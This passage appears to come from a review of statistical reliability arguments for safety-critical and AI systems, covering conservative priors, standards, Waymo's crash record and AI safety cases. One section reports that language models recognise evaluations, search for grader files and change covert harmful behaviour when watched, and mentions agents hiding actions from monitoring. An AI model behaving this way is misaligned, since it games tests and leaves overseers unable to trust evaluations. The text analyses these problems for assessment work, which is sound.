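Suppose a car has driven 200 million miles without a death, with θ at 0.9 and the same goal and human benchmark as before. Solving for q gives 5.3 × 10^−9 deaths per mile, less than half the human rate of 1.09 × 10^−8. Because both points of the insurer's prior lie below the human rate, an assessor who uses that prior to answer the regulator's question will conclude that the car is certainly safer than human drivers, when the correct worst-case confidence is 98.7%.

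The opposite mistake also produces an optimistic estimate. The regulator's prior gives an expected 2.5 × 10^−10 deaths per mile, but the true worst case is 3.1 × 10^−10, about a quarter higher. The two priors coincide only after about 96 million miles, when q happens to equal the human rate.

These errors are smaller than some others, but an assessor can make them while believing that every step was cautious. A prior taken from a published safety case is conservative only for the measure and the record it was derived for, so Zhao and colleagues insist on a proof for each new measure.

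### Models that recognise tests

Even a detailed record of independent tests is weak evidence of how a system will perform in use if the system behaves differently under test. An analyst can find ordinary mismatches, such as too few tests on wet nights, by comparing test conditions with operating conditions. Some language models create a mismatch that is harder to see, because they can infer from the wording or set-up that they are being tested and change their answers.

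*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) is a talk on work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, showed awareness of being evaluated at a rate of 1% to 2%. The rate reached 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. These figures come from different models, so they do not measure growth within one model. Some models reasoned about the grader's criteria and searched for files with names such as "grader.py". Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed awareness of being evaluated and decreased when they introduced it.

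In the version of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* on the OpenAI site, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that this reasoning increased during training aimed at improving capabilities. They saw the increase in OpenAI's o3 and newer models, across a variety of tasks. A model can therefore become more aware of tests even when nobody trains it to detect them.

When a model can recognise tests, the effect on a reliability calculation depends on which ones it recognises. If it recognises a random 20.6% of them and always behaves well on those, only the other 79.4% can reveal a failure. Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 then takes 3,772 failure-free tests instead of 2,995, an increase that a developer could easily run.

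But recognition is unlikely to be random, because tests for dangerous behaviour often include unusual opportunities to misbehave. Suppose that 1% of conversations give a model the chance to leak confidential data, and that it does so in a tenth of them, so its failure probability is one in 1,000. If it recognises every test that offers this chance, and no others, the overall recognition rate is only 1%, yet the model passes every test. The test record then cannot distinguish a bad system from a good one, just as when λ equals 1.

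If a model's behaviour changes only in the tests it recognises, its failure probability in use is at most the bound from testing plus the fraction of tests it recognises. If testing supports a bound of one in 1,000, the bound in use is about 1.1% when the model recognises 1% of tests, and about 21% when it recognises 20.6%. Researchers who measure recognition from a model's written reasoning may underestimate it, since a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it.

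Test recognition can also distort comparisons between versions. Suppose a model fails in 1% of cases when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If training raises random recognition from 2% to 20.6%, the measured failure rate falls from 0.98% to 0.79%, an apparent improvement of 19%, although the model is no safer in use. An assessor might take this as evidence for φ, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one.

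Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations. They can also suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. Unchanged behaviour would be reassuring only if the suppression removed all the awareness and altered nothing else. Running more of the same tests would not solve the problem. Test awareness matters much less for a simple pedestrian detector, which does not reason about why it has received an image, although it may still respond differently to simulated images.

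### Doubt about the assumptions themselves

An assessor can seldom be certain that all these assumptions hold. Let A stand for the statement that they do, and let C be the confidence in a reliability claim if A is true. By the rule for total probability,

P(claim) = P(A) × C + P(not A) × P(claim if not A) ≥ P(A) × C.

The inequality holds because the second term cannot be negative. If C is 95% and the model doubt, P(not A), is 10%, confidence in the claim is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. It could be as high as 95.5% if the claim were certain to be true even when A is false, but the calculation gives no reason to expect that.

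A similar calculation applies to classical confidence. A system worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing a sound test, but it may be certain to pass a flawed one. If there is a 10% chance that the test is flawed, its chance of passing may be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

More testing cannot overcome this limit. Even if C reaches 100%, the argument cannot guarantee 95% confidence when the doubt exceeds 5%. If C is 99%, the doubt can be at most 4%. Engineers who have already tested extensively may therefore gain more by investigating an assumption than by testing further.

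The assessor must also use the doubt that remains after seeing the test results. In the earlier table, the assessor began with a 1% doubt about independence. After 500,000 failure-free tests, that doubt rises to 66% in the worst case, because correlated tests are a better explanation for such a record than a good system is. An assessor who kept the doubt at 1% would report at least 99% confidence instead of 34%.

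Even a small doubt about an argument's assumptions can account for most of the expected failure probability. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses if the assumptions hold and once in 1,000 if they do not. If there is a 10% chance that they do not hold, the expected failure probability is about one in 10,000. Reducing the one-in-a-million figure to one in a billion would barely change this total, whereas halving the 10% chance would nearly halve it.

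Sensitivity analysis can show which doubtful assumptions affect the conclusion. Salako and Zhao recommend replacing a questionable model with a slightly wider one that includes the original as a special case, an approach that the statistician David Draper proposed in 1995. Their Klotz model does this for the independence assumption. The assessor then needs to investigate that assumption only if the conclusion changes appreciably over the plausible range of δ. But the wider model has assumptions of its own, such as a failure probability that stays constant over time, and widening it again would still leave others. The analysis also doesn't show how likely an assumption is to be false, so someone still has to judge that.

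A second argument can protect against the failure of the first, but as with redundant channels, its value depends on how likely both are to fail from a common cause. Suppose that road tests and a proof of the safety monitor each support a claim with 95% confidence when their own assumptions hold, whether or not the other's do, and that each set of assumptions has a 10% chance of being false. If these doubts are independent, there is a 1% chance that both arguments fail, and the guaranteed confidence rises from 85.5% with one argument to 94% with both. If eight of the ten percentage points come from a shared assumption, it rises only to about 87%.

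Many pairs of arguments share more than they appear to. A simulation and a statistical test may use the same operational profile, and a curve may be fitted to near misses from the same log as the failure-free miles. A proof about the monitor has less in common with a road test, unless both rely on the same definition of a dangerous situation. When arguments are combined, favourable evidence can even undermine confidence, as in the table. Salako and Zhao cite a 2007 analysis of such "multilegged" arguments by Bev Littlewood and David Wright as an earlier demonstration of this effect.

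Monitoring after release can expose a false assumption, but it cannot add to the confidence on which the release was based. It works best when an error shows up long before a serious failure, such as when the share of night driving drifts from the assumed profile. It can also quickly reveal a gross error in the failure rate. If a system that is supposed to fail once in a million uses actually fails once in 10,000, a fleet with 30,000 uses a day has a 95% chance of at least one failure on the first day, though if failures can be fatal, that first failure may kill someone.

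Monitoring a language model in real use has the further advantage that there is no test for the model to recognise. The developer still has to detect the failures. If the model hides harmful actions from its users and the monitoring program also misses them, the record will look failure-free, as it would in a test with a faulty oracle. Checking a random sample of conversations by other means would estimate how many failures the program misses, but for very rare failures the sample would have to be about as large as the tests that the developer lacked the resources to run.

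## Use and criticism in safety standards and certification

Most safety standards set numerical targets for a whole system, but assessors judge its software by how developers specified, built and checked it. A company that wants assessors to accept a model-based reliability estimate has to justify it under rules written mainly for other kinds of evidence.

### Numerical targets and unquantified software

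IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts on rare demands, the highest permitted failure probability falls from one in ten at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4. For a function in continuous use, the limit falls from 10^−5 to 10^−8 dangerous failures an hour. The 2010 edition includes probabilistic testing among its recommended techniques, and an annex on existing software tabulates the formula for failure-free evidence. At 95% confidence, demonstrating SIL 4 requires about 30,000 failure-free demands for an on-demand function, which is often feasible, and 300 million failure-free hours for a continuous function, which is seldom feasible.

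Developers can also reach a level without such a test by following design and checking techniques, which are stricter for higher levels. This assumes that systems built this way achieve the failure rate set for that level. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 objection applies, because engineers could confirm the assumption only by measuring the failure rates of earlier systems.

The 2010 edition gives developers of learned components little help. It mentions artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults, and advises against that use at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI components by how far engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards to them, but it contains only guidance, not requirements.

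EN 50129 allows a SIL 4 railway signalling function to cause a hazard at most once in 100 million hours. Engineers calculate how much random hardware faults contribute to this rate. They address design and software faults through process alone, because these belong to what the standard calls the non-quantifiable part of safety integrity. DO-178C, the main guideline for aircraft software, likewise gives no guidance on software reliability models, because its committee found none whose results deserved confidence.

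Aviation relies on tests derived from requirements and a measure of how thoroughly those tests exercise the code. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that the most critical software must pass tests in which every decision, and every condition within a decision, takes every possible outcome. For the rule "brake if the obstacle is near and the car is moving", testers have to try near and distant obstacles, and moving and stationary cars. A neural network has few such decisions because it performs much the same arithmetic on every image. Testers can easily activate every artificial neuron, but Goodloe considers this measure of little value. He adds that testers can't derive tests from requirements when the only specification of a hummingbird is a large collection of pictures.

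Goodloe, who works at NASA, recommends using machine learning first where a precise specification exists. For example, engineers already know how to build an aircraft collision-avoidance system by conventional means, so they can specify what a learned version should do and test it against that specification.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since begun to write rules for learned components. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers systems that assist pilots or work alongside them, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In the concept paper, EASA asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises to new data. Such a bound is a reliability claim, but usually a modest one. If a network gets 1% of 10,000 independent test images wrong, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, implies with 95% confidence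 that its true error rate is at most 2.2%. To get from that bound to aviation's targets, an applicant would need a model of the system's architecture, which brings its own assumptions about independence.

### Credit for years of service

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, allows a product's years of past service to count as evidence of its safety through a proven-in-use argument. Salako and Muhammad still treat the 2018 edition as the baseline in 2026. The standard assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, according to how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The manufacturer then has to show that observable incidents, meaning failures that could have led to the hazard, stay below a limit for that level.

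The standard asks for only 70% confidence. The formula for failure-free evidence therefore gives −ln(0.3)/p, or about 1.2/p hours, instead of 3/p.

| Level | Limit, incidents per hour | Failure-free hours at 70% | Failure-free hours at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | 10^−7 | 12 million | 30 million |
| ASIL B and C | 10^−8 | 120 million | 300 million |
| ASIL D | 10^−9 | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |

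Carmakers can accumulate the operating hours that ISO 26262 requires for a proven-in-use argument when they fit a part to millions of vehicles, but a driverless fleet cannot yet. At the 25 miles an hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles amount to 10.9 million hours, slightly too few for ASIL A and less than 1% of the requirement for ASIL D. Those miles also cover many software releases, whereas the argument requires a product that has not changed in any way that matters to safety. DO-178C has a provision for service history with similar conditions. Neither standard has an equivalent of φ, the probability that a change did no harm, so an assessor cannot give partial credit for a record from before a change.

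ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers shortcomings in systems that run as designed, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, developers choose an acceptance criterion, such as a tolerable rate of harm, and derive from it a validation target that they can test. Suppose they accept harm from needless emergency braking once in 100 million hours. Most needless braking harms nobody, because no car is close behind or its driver reacts in time. If one case in 1,000 causes harm, they can tolerate one case of needless braking in 100,000 hours, and about 300,000 hours without any would support that rate at 95% confidence. This test is a thousand times shorter than testing the harm rate directly, but only because of the assumed ratio, so the ratio needs evidence too.

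ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, gives assessors a structure for examining a safety case. Neither sets a failure rate that every learned component must meet, so the developer remains responsible for choosing a target and justifying it statistically.

### The UN rules and the credibility of simulators

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries with other approval systems, such as the United States. Each country must put it into effect through its own regulatory process, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous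 Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the draft by the law firm Sidley.

Both texts require a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after release. Sidley describes the approach as safety assurance rather than stated performance metrics. In a session report on the regulatory site GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer may therefore present a Bayesian calculation or an accelerated simulation, and the approval authority has to judge it without a prescribed threshold.

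The January 2026 draft required a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Accident statistics do not provide a crash rate for such a driver, because they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo uses a comparable benchmark in its collision-avoidance tests, a driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. That benchmark has no matching crash rate from real roads, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Anyone who wants to show statistically that a car meets the UN standard will need a model of the human driver as well as one of the car.

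An earlier European Union regulation, from 2022, suggests 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion and lets manufacturers use other measures. Demonstrating that rate directly, at 95% confidence, would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour.

The UN rules accept simulation, but manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) covers frameworks for assessing simulators and adds explanations and examples, but no new obligations.

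Medical-device engineers have a more developed procedure, ASME V&V 40, which dates from 2018. They first state the question a computer model will help answer and the model's exact role in answering it. They then rate the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much it influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation that supports a large clinical trial needs less checking than one that replaces a bench test of a heart valve. Finally, they set goals for matters such as numerical accuracy and agreement with experiments, and judge whether the evidence meets them.

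This procedure leads to a judgement that a model is good enough for one purpose. It does not require an estimate, corrected for the simulation gap, of how often the device will fail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its 2023 guidance on the same approach, but the guidance covers only models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models.

For many learned medical devices, the FDA can rely on direct tests because the targets are moderate. In the trial behind its 2018 authorisation, IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of the other patients. About 800 patients were enough to measure these rates. Manufacturers can also submit a plan for future changes to a device, then release a retrained model without a new application if it passes the tests in the plan.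 The plan covers much of what an assessor would need to support φ, although the FDA does not ask for that probability.

### Statistical testing of a reactor's software

Nuclear protection software is the clearest precedent for statistical testing. Ashmore notes that in the 1990s engineers numerically estimated the reliability of the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software shuts the reactor down when measurements such as pressure or temperature leave their safe range. Testers can simulate the sensor readings of many emergencies instead of waiting for real ones. Claiming with 99% confidence that the software fails on at most one in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

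The British nuclear regulator does not accept such a result on its own. Its guidance for computer-based safety systems has two parts: evidence that the developers worked to a high standard, and independent checks of the finished product, including statistical testing. Sizewell B also has a second protection system that does not depend on the software.

Testing nuclear protection software with simulated emergencies is practicable because the software stays fixed for years, takes a limited set of measurements and has a written specification against which testers can check its answers. The demands on it are also separate events, so the outcome of one simulated emergency need not affect the next. A pedestrian detector lacks most of these properties. Even for nuclear software, testers still need to justify the mix of emergencies they simulate.

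### What Waymo's record settles

Waymo publishes its crash record and an account of its safety case. Favarò and colleagues (2023) explain how the company argues that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and a 2025 sequel sets out the criteria for approving a new software release. The criteria cover the design of the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. The papers describe the reasoning and the kinds of evidence but not the measurements for any particular release, so an outsider cannot reproduce the conclusion.

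Outsiders can examine the crash record. The table gives the totals to the end of June 2026. The published percentages imply the numbers of crashes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Crashes with | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
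| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These results depend on a model of human drivers, but no longer on a prior, a simulator or an extrapolation. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the expected number by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The company also weights the human crash rates by the areas where its cars drive, much as an analyst weights failure rates by an operational profile. This matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The weighting does not account for the time of day because data on when people drive are lacking.

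The improvement varies widely between types of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. The improvement also depends on which outcome is measured. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, which describes the insurers' study of 50 million miles, reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 35% fewer crashes of any severity than human drivers in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, they were involved in 4% more.

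Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately, but its serious crashes include the fatal ones, so the serious-crash rate sets an upper limit on the fatal-crash rate. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.9 per 100 million miles. That limit is higher than the national death rate for human drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles.

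A lower limit requires an assumption about how often serious crashes are fatal. If one in 20 were, the limit would fall to 0.14 per 100 million miles, far below the human rate. If the motorcyclist's death in September 2025 is included, at least one of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal. The chance of that would be 14% if the true fraction were one in 20, so three crashes are too few to confirm the assumption or rule it out. Cars that avoid most ordinary crashes may also have an unusual mix of severe ones.

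Comparisons of death rates also depend on whether they count events or the vehicles involved. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide, which is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 vehicles involved in such crashes per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. A fleet that counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars therefore faces a stricter test than a human driver would.

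Waymo also uses simulation as evidence about fatalities. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of crashes people cause, but it cannot reveal crashes that only the software would cause, because the sample contains none.

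The record also combines many software releases. Waymo acknowledges that separating them would leave too few miles for each, and says it uses its safety framework and safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether a new release is safe enough. The record shows that this process has worked well so far on the city streets where Waymo operates. Using the record to support the next release still requires an argument that the release is no worse, and using it for snow or motorways requires an argument about the operational profile.

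### Bloomfield and Rushby's objection

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot justify confidence in critical systems. They note that aircraft must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and that the public may demand nearly as much from driverless cars. They quote a former head of Volkswagen, who said that cutting Germany's annual road deaths from 3,200 to 320 would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused the remaining 320. On that view, driverless cars might need to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

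They add that even a claim of one failure in 1,000 is hard to test. Engineers need realistic tests and a correct oracle, and they also need to rule out faults that develop over time, such as data slowly accumulating in memory.

Engineers can manage with few tests of a conventional system because they understand it. They examine the design until they are confident that it contains few or no faults, and use testing to confirm this. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no faults. They say that after n hours without a failure, the assessor can expect another 10n. The formula for staged deployment gives a worst-case probability of 96% that those 10n hours will pass without a failure. Nearly all of that comes from the initial 95%, and an assessor who began at 50% would reach only about 60%.

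Bloomfield and Rushby recommend conservative Bayesian inference for conventional software, but disagree with those who would apply it directly to a neural network. Nobody understands how a large network works internally well enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults, and they consider such understanding out of reach at present. In their view, better training and robustness checks are good practice but do not amount to assurance.

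They propose trusting the learned components as little as possible and surrounding them with guards. The easy case is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so the safety argument does not involve the learned controller.

A car is much harder to guard because the guard needs information about what is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's plans against the same model of the road would have had the same error.

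Their preferred design for a car therefore has several layers:

- Two or more different learned perception systems contribute to a shared model of the surroundings.
- A conventional guard checks every planned action against that model. It is only as good as the model, so it earns weak assurance.
- A separate backup, with its own simple sensors and no machine learning, brakes or takes other emergency action if the first two layers fail.

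Engineers can verify the backup thoroughly, and the overall claim depends on it. The upper layers keep its interventions rare, because abrupt braking annoys passengers and can cause other crashes. Nuclear plants similarly use a limitation system, which is meant to keep the reactor within bounds before the shutdown system has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several specialised backups, such as one for dense traffic and one for motorways, with a verified detector to choose between them.

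The weak point is the range of dangers the backup can handle. Suppose that the learned layers create a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours and that the backup fails in one of every 10,000 situations it can handle. If it can handle every such situation, the car has an accident once in 100 million hours. If it can handle only 80% of them, the rate is about one in 50,000 hours, and making the backup more reliable would barely improve it. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this difficulty and cite tests in which existing cars' emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against cars crossing at a junction.

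Waymo's results show that a system with learned perception can achieve a low rate of serious crashes, and that enough driving can demonstrate it. They do not refute the argument, which concerns what anyone can justify before release. That argument is strongest for new systems and for failures too rare to count even in a large fleet.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to measure safety performance indicators, for which UL 4600 has extensive requirements. For example, if a safety case assumes that a car stays at least a metre from pedestrians, the operator counts how often it comes closer. Frequent violations show that something in the car or the safety case is wrong, usually long before anyone is hurt.

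### The dispute over putting a number on software

Some engineers object to quantifying software reliability at all. Software does not wear out, and the same program gives the same output for the same input, so a failure probability may seem meaningless. In the urn model, the probability comes from the random arrival of inputs. A more practical objection is false precision. An estimate of 3.2 × 10^−6 looks like a measurement even if it rests on a guessed operational profile, and analysts who enter it in a fault tree may forget where it came from.

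Ashmore argues that, for many design decisions, the figures need to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. The fault tree needs some value for the software, so leaving the software out does not avoid the problem of estimating one. A very high guess can misdirect effort just as an implausibly low one does.

British law requires companies to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore concludes that a company that only followed a standard, when it could have estimated its software's reliability, may have missed a chance to reduce risk. He doubts that standards will ever require such estimates, because they are impractical for some software, such as programs that run continuously and would need millions of hours of testing.

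He is more optimistic about monitors, because if only a few million different inputs should trigger an emergency stop, testers can try all of them. The guards that Bloomfield and Rushby want are the components most likely to be testable in this way, so the two sides agree that a reliability figure is easiest to defend for guards.

Conservative Bayesian inference is its developers' response to the criticism of false precision. It removes precision that came only from the shape of a prior, but does not correct errors in what the assessor stated. Even a 10% doubt about the assumptions limits the guaranteed confidence to 90%, so a second or third significant figure is rarely meaningful.

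### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose models have begun to adopt safety cases, but the best-known examples contain few reliability claims of this kind. In one common form, the inability argument, developers claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, because it scored below a threshold on relevant tasks. This claim is about capability and does not give a probability of failure per use. Its main weakness is that the testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability.

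In 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method for structuring safety cases to an inability argument. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, but thought the attempt was worthwhile because it exposed weaknesses in the argument.

Two sketches from 2025 come closer to the calculations used for cars. Korbak and colleagues considered a company that uses a possibly untrustworthy AI agent internally. A red team, acting as an adversary, makes the agent try to steal data to test whether the company's safeguards stop it. The company then extrapolates conservatively from the results to the probability of a theft in real use. Clymer and colleagues estimated how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards on a public assistant, and used the estimate in a model of how many people would persist. Both sketches are hypothetical. They describe what a company would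 have to measure, but give no failure probability for a product in use.

In its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic assessed real models and judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that they would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. It based this judgement on evaluations of the models' behaviour and abilities and on its monitoring, rather than deriving it from a failure rate and a number of independent trials.

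Red-team results are difficult to convert into a failure rate. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would still allow 3,000 successes in a million attempts. Real attackers also adapt, so their attempts do not follow the testers' distribution. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise developers who speak of existential risk but rely on tests and red teams without analysing how the harm would occur. Existential risk might call for a failure rate as low as 10^−12.
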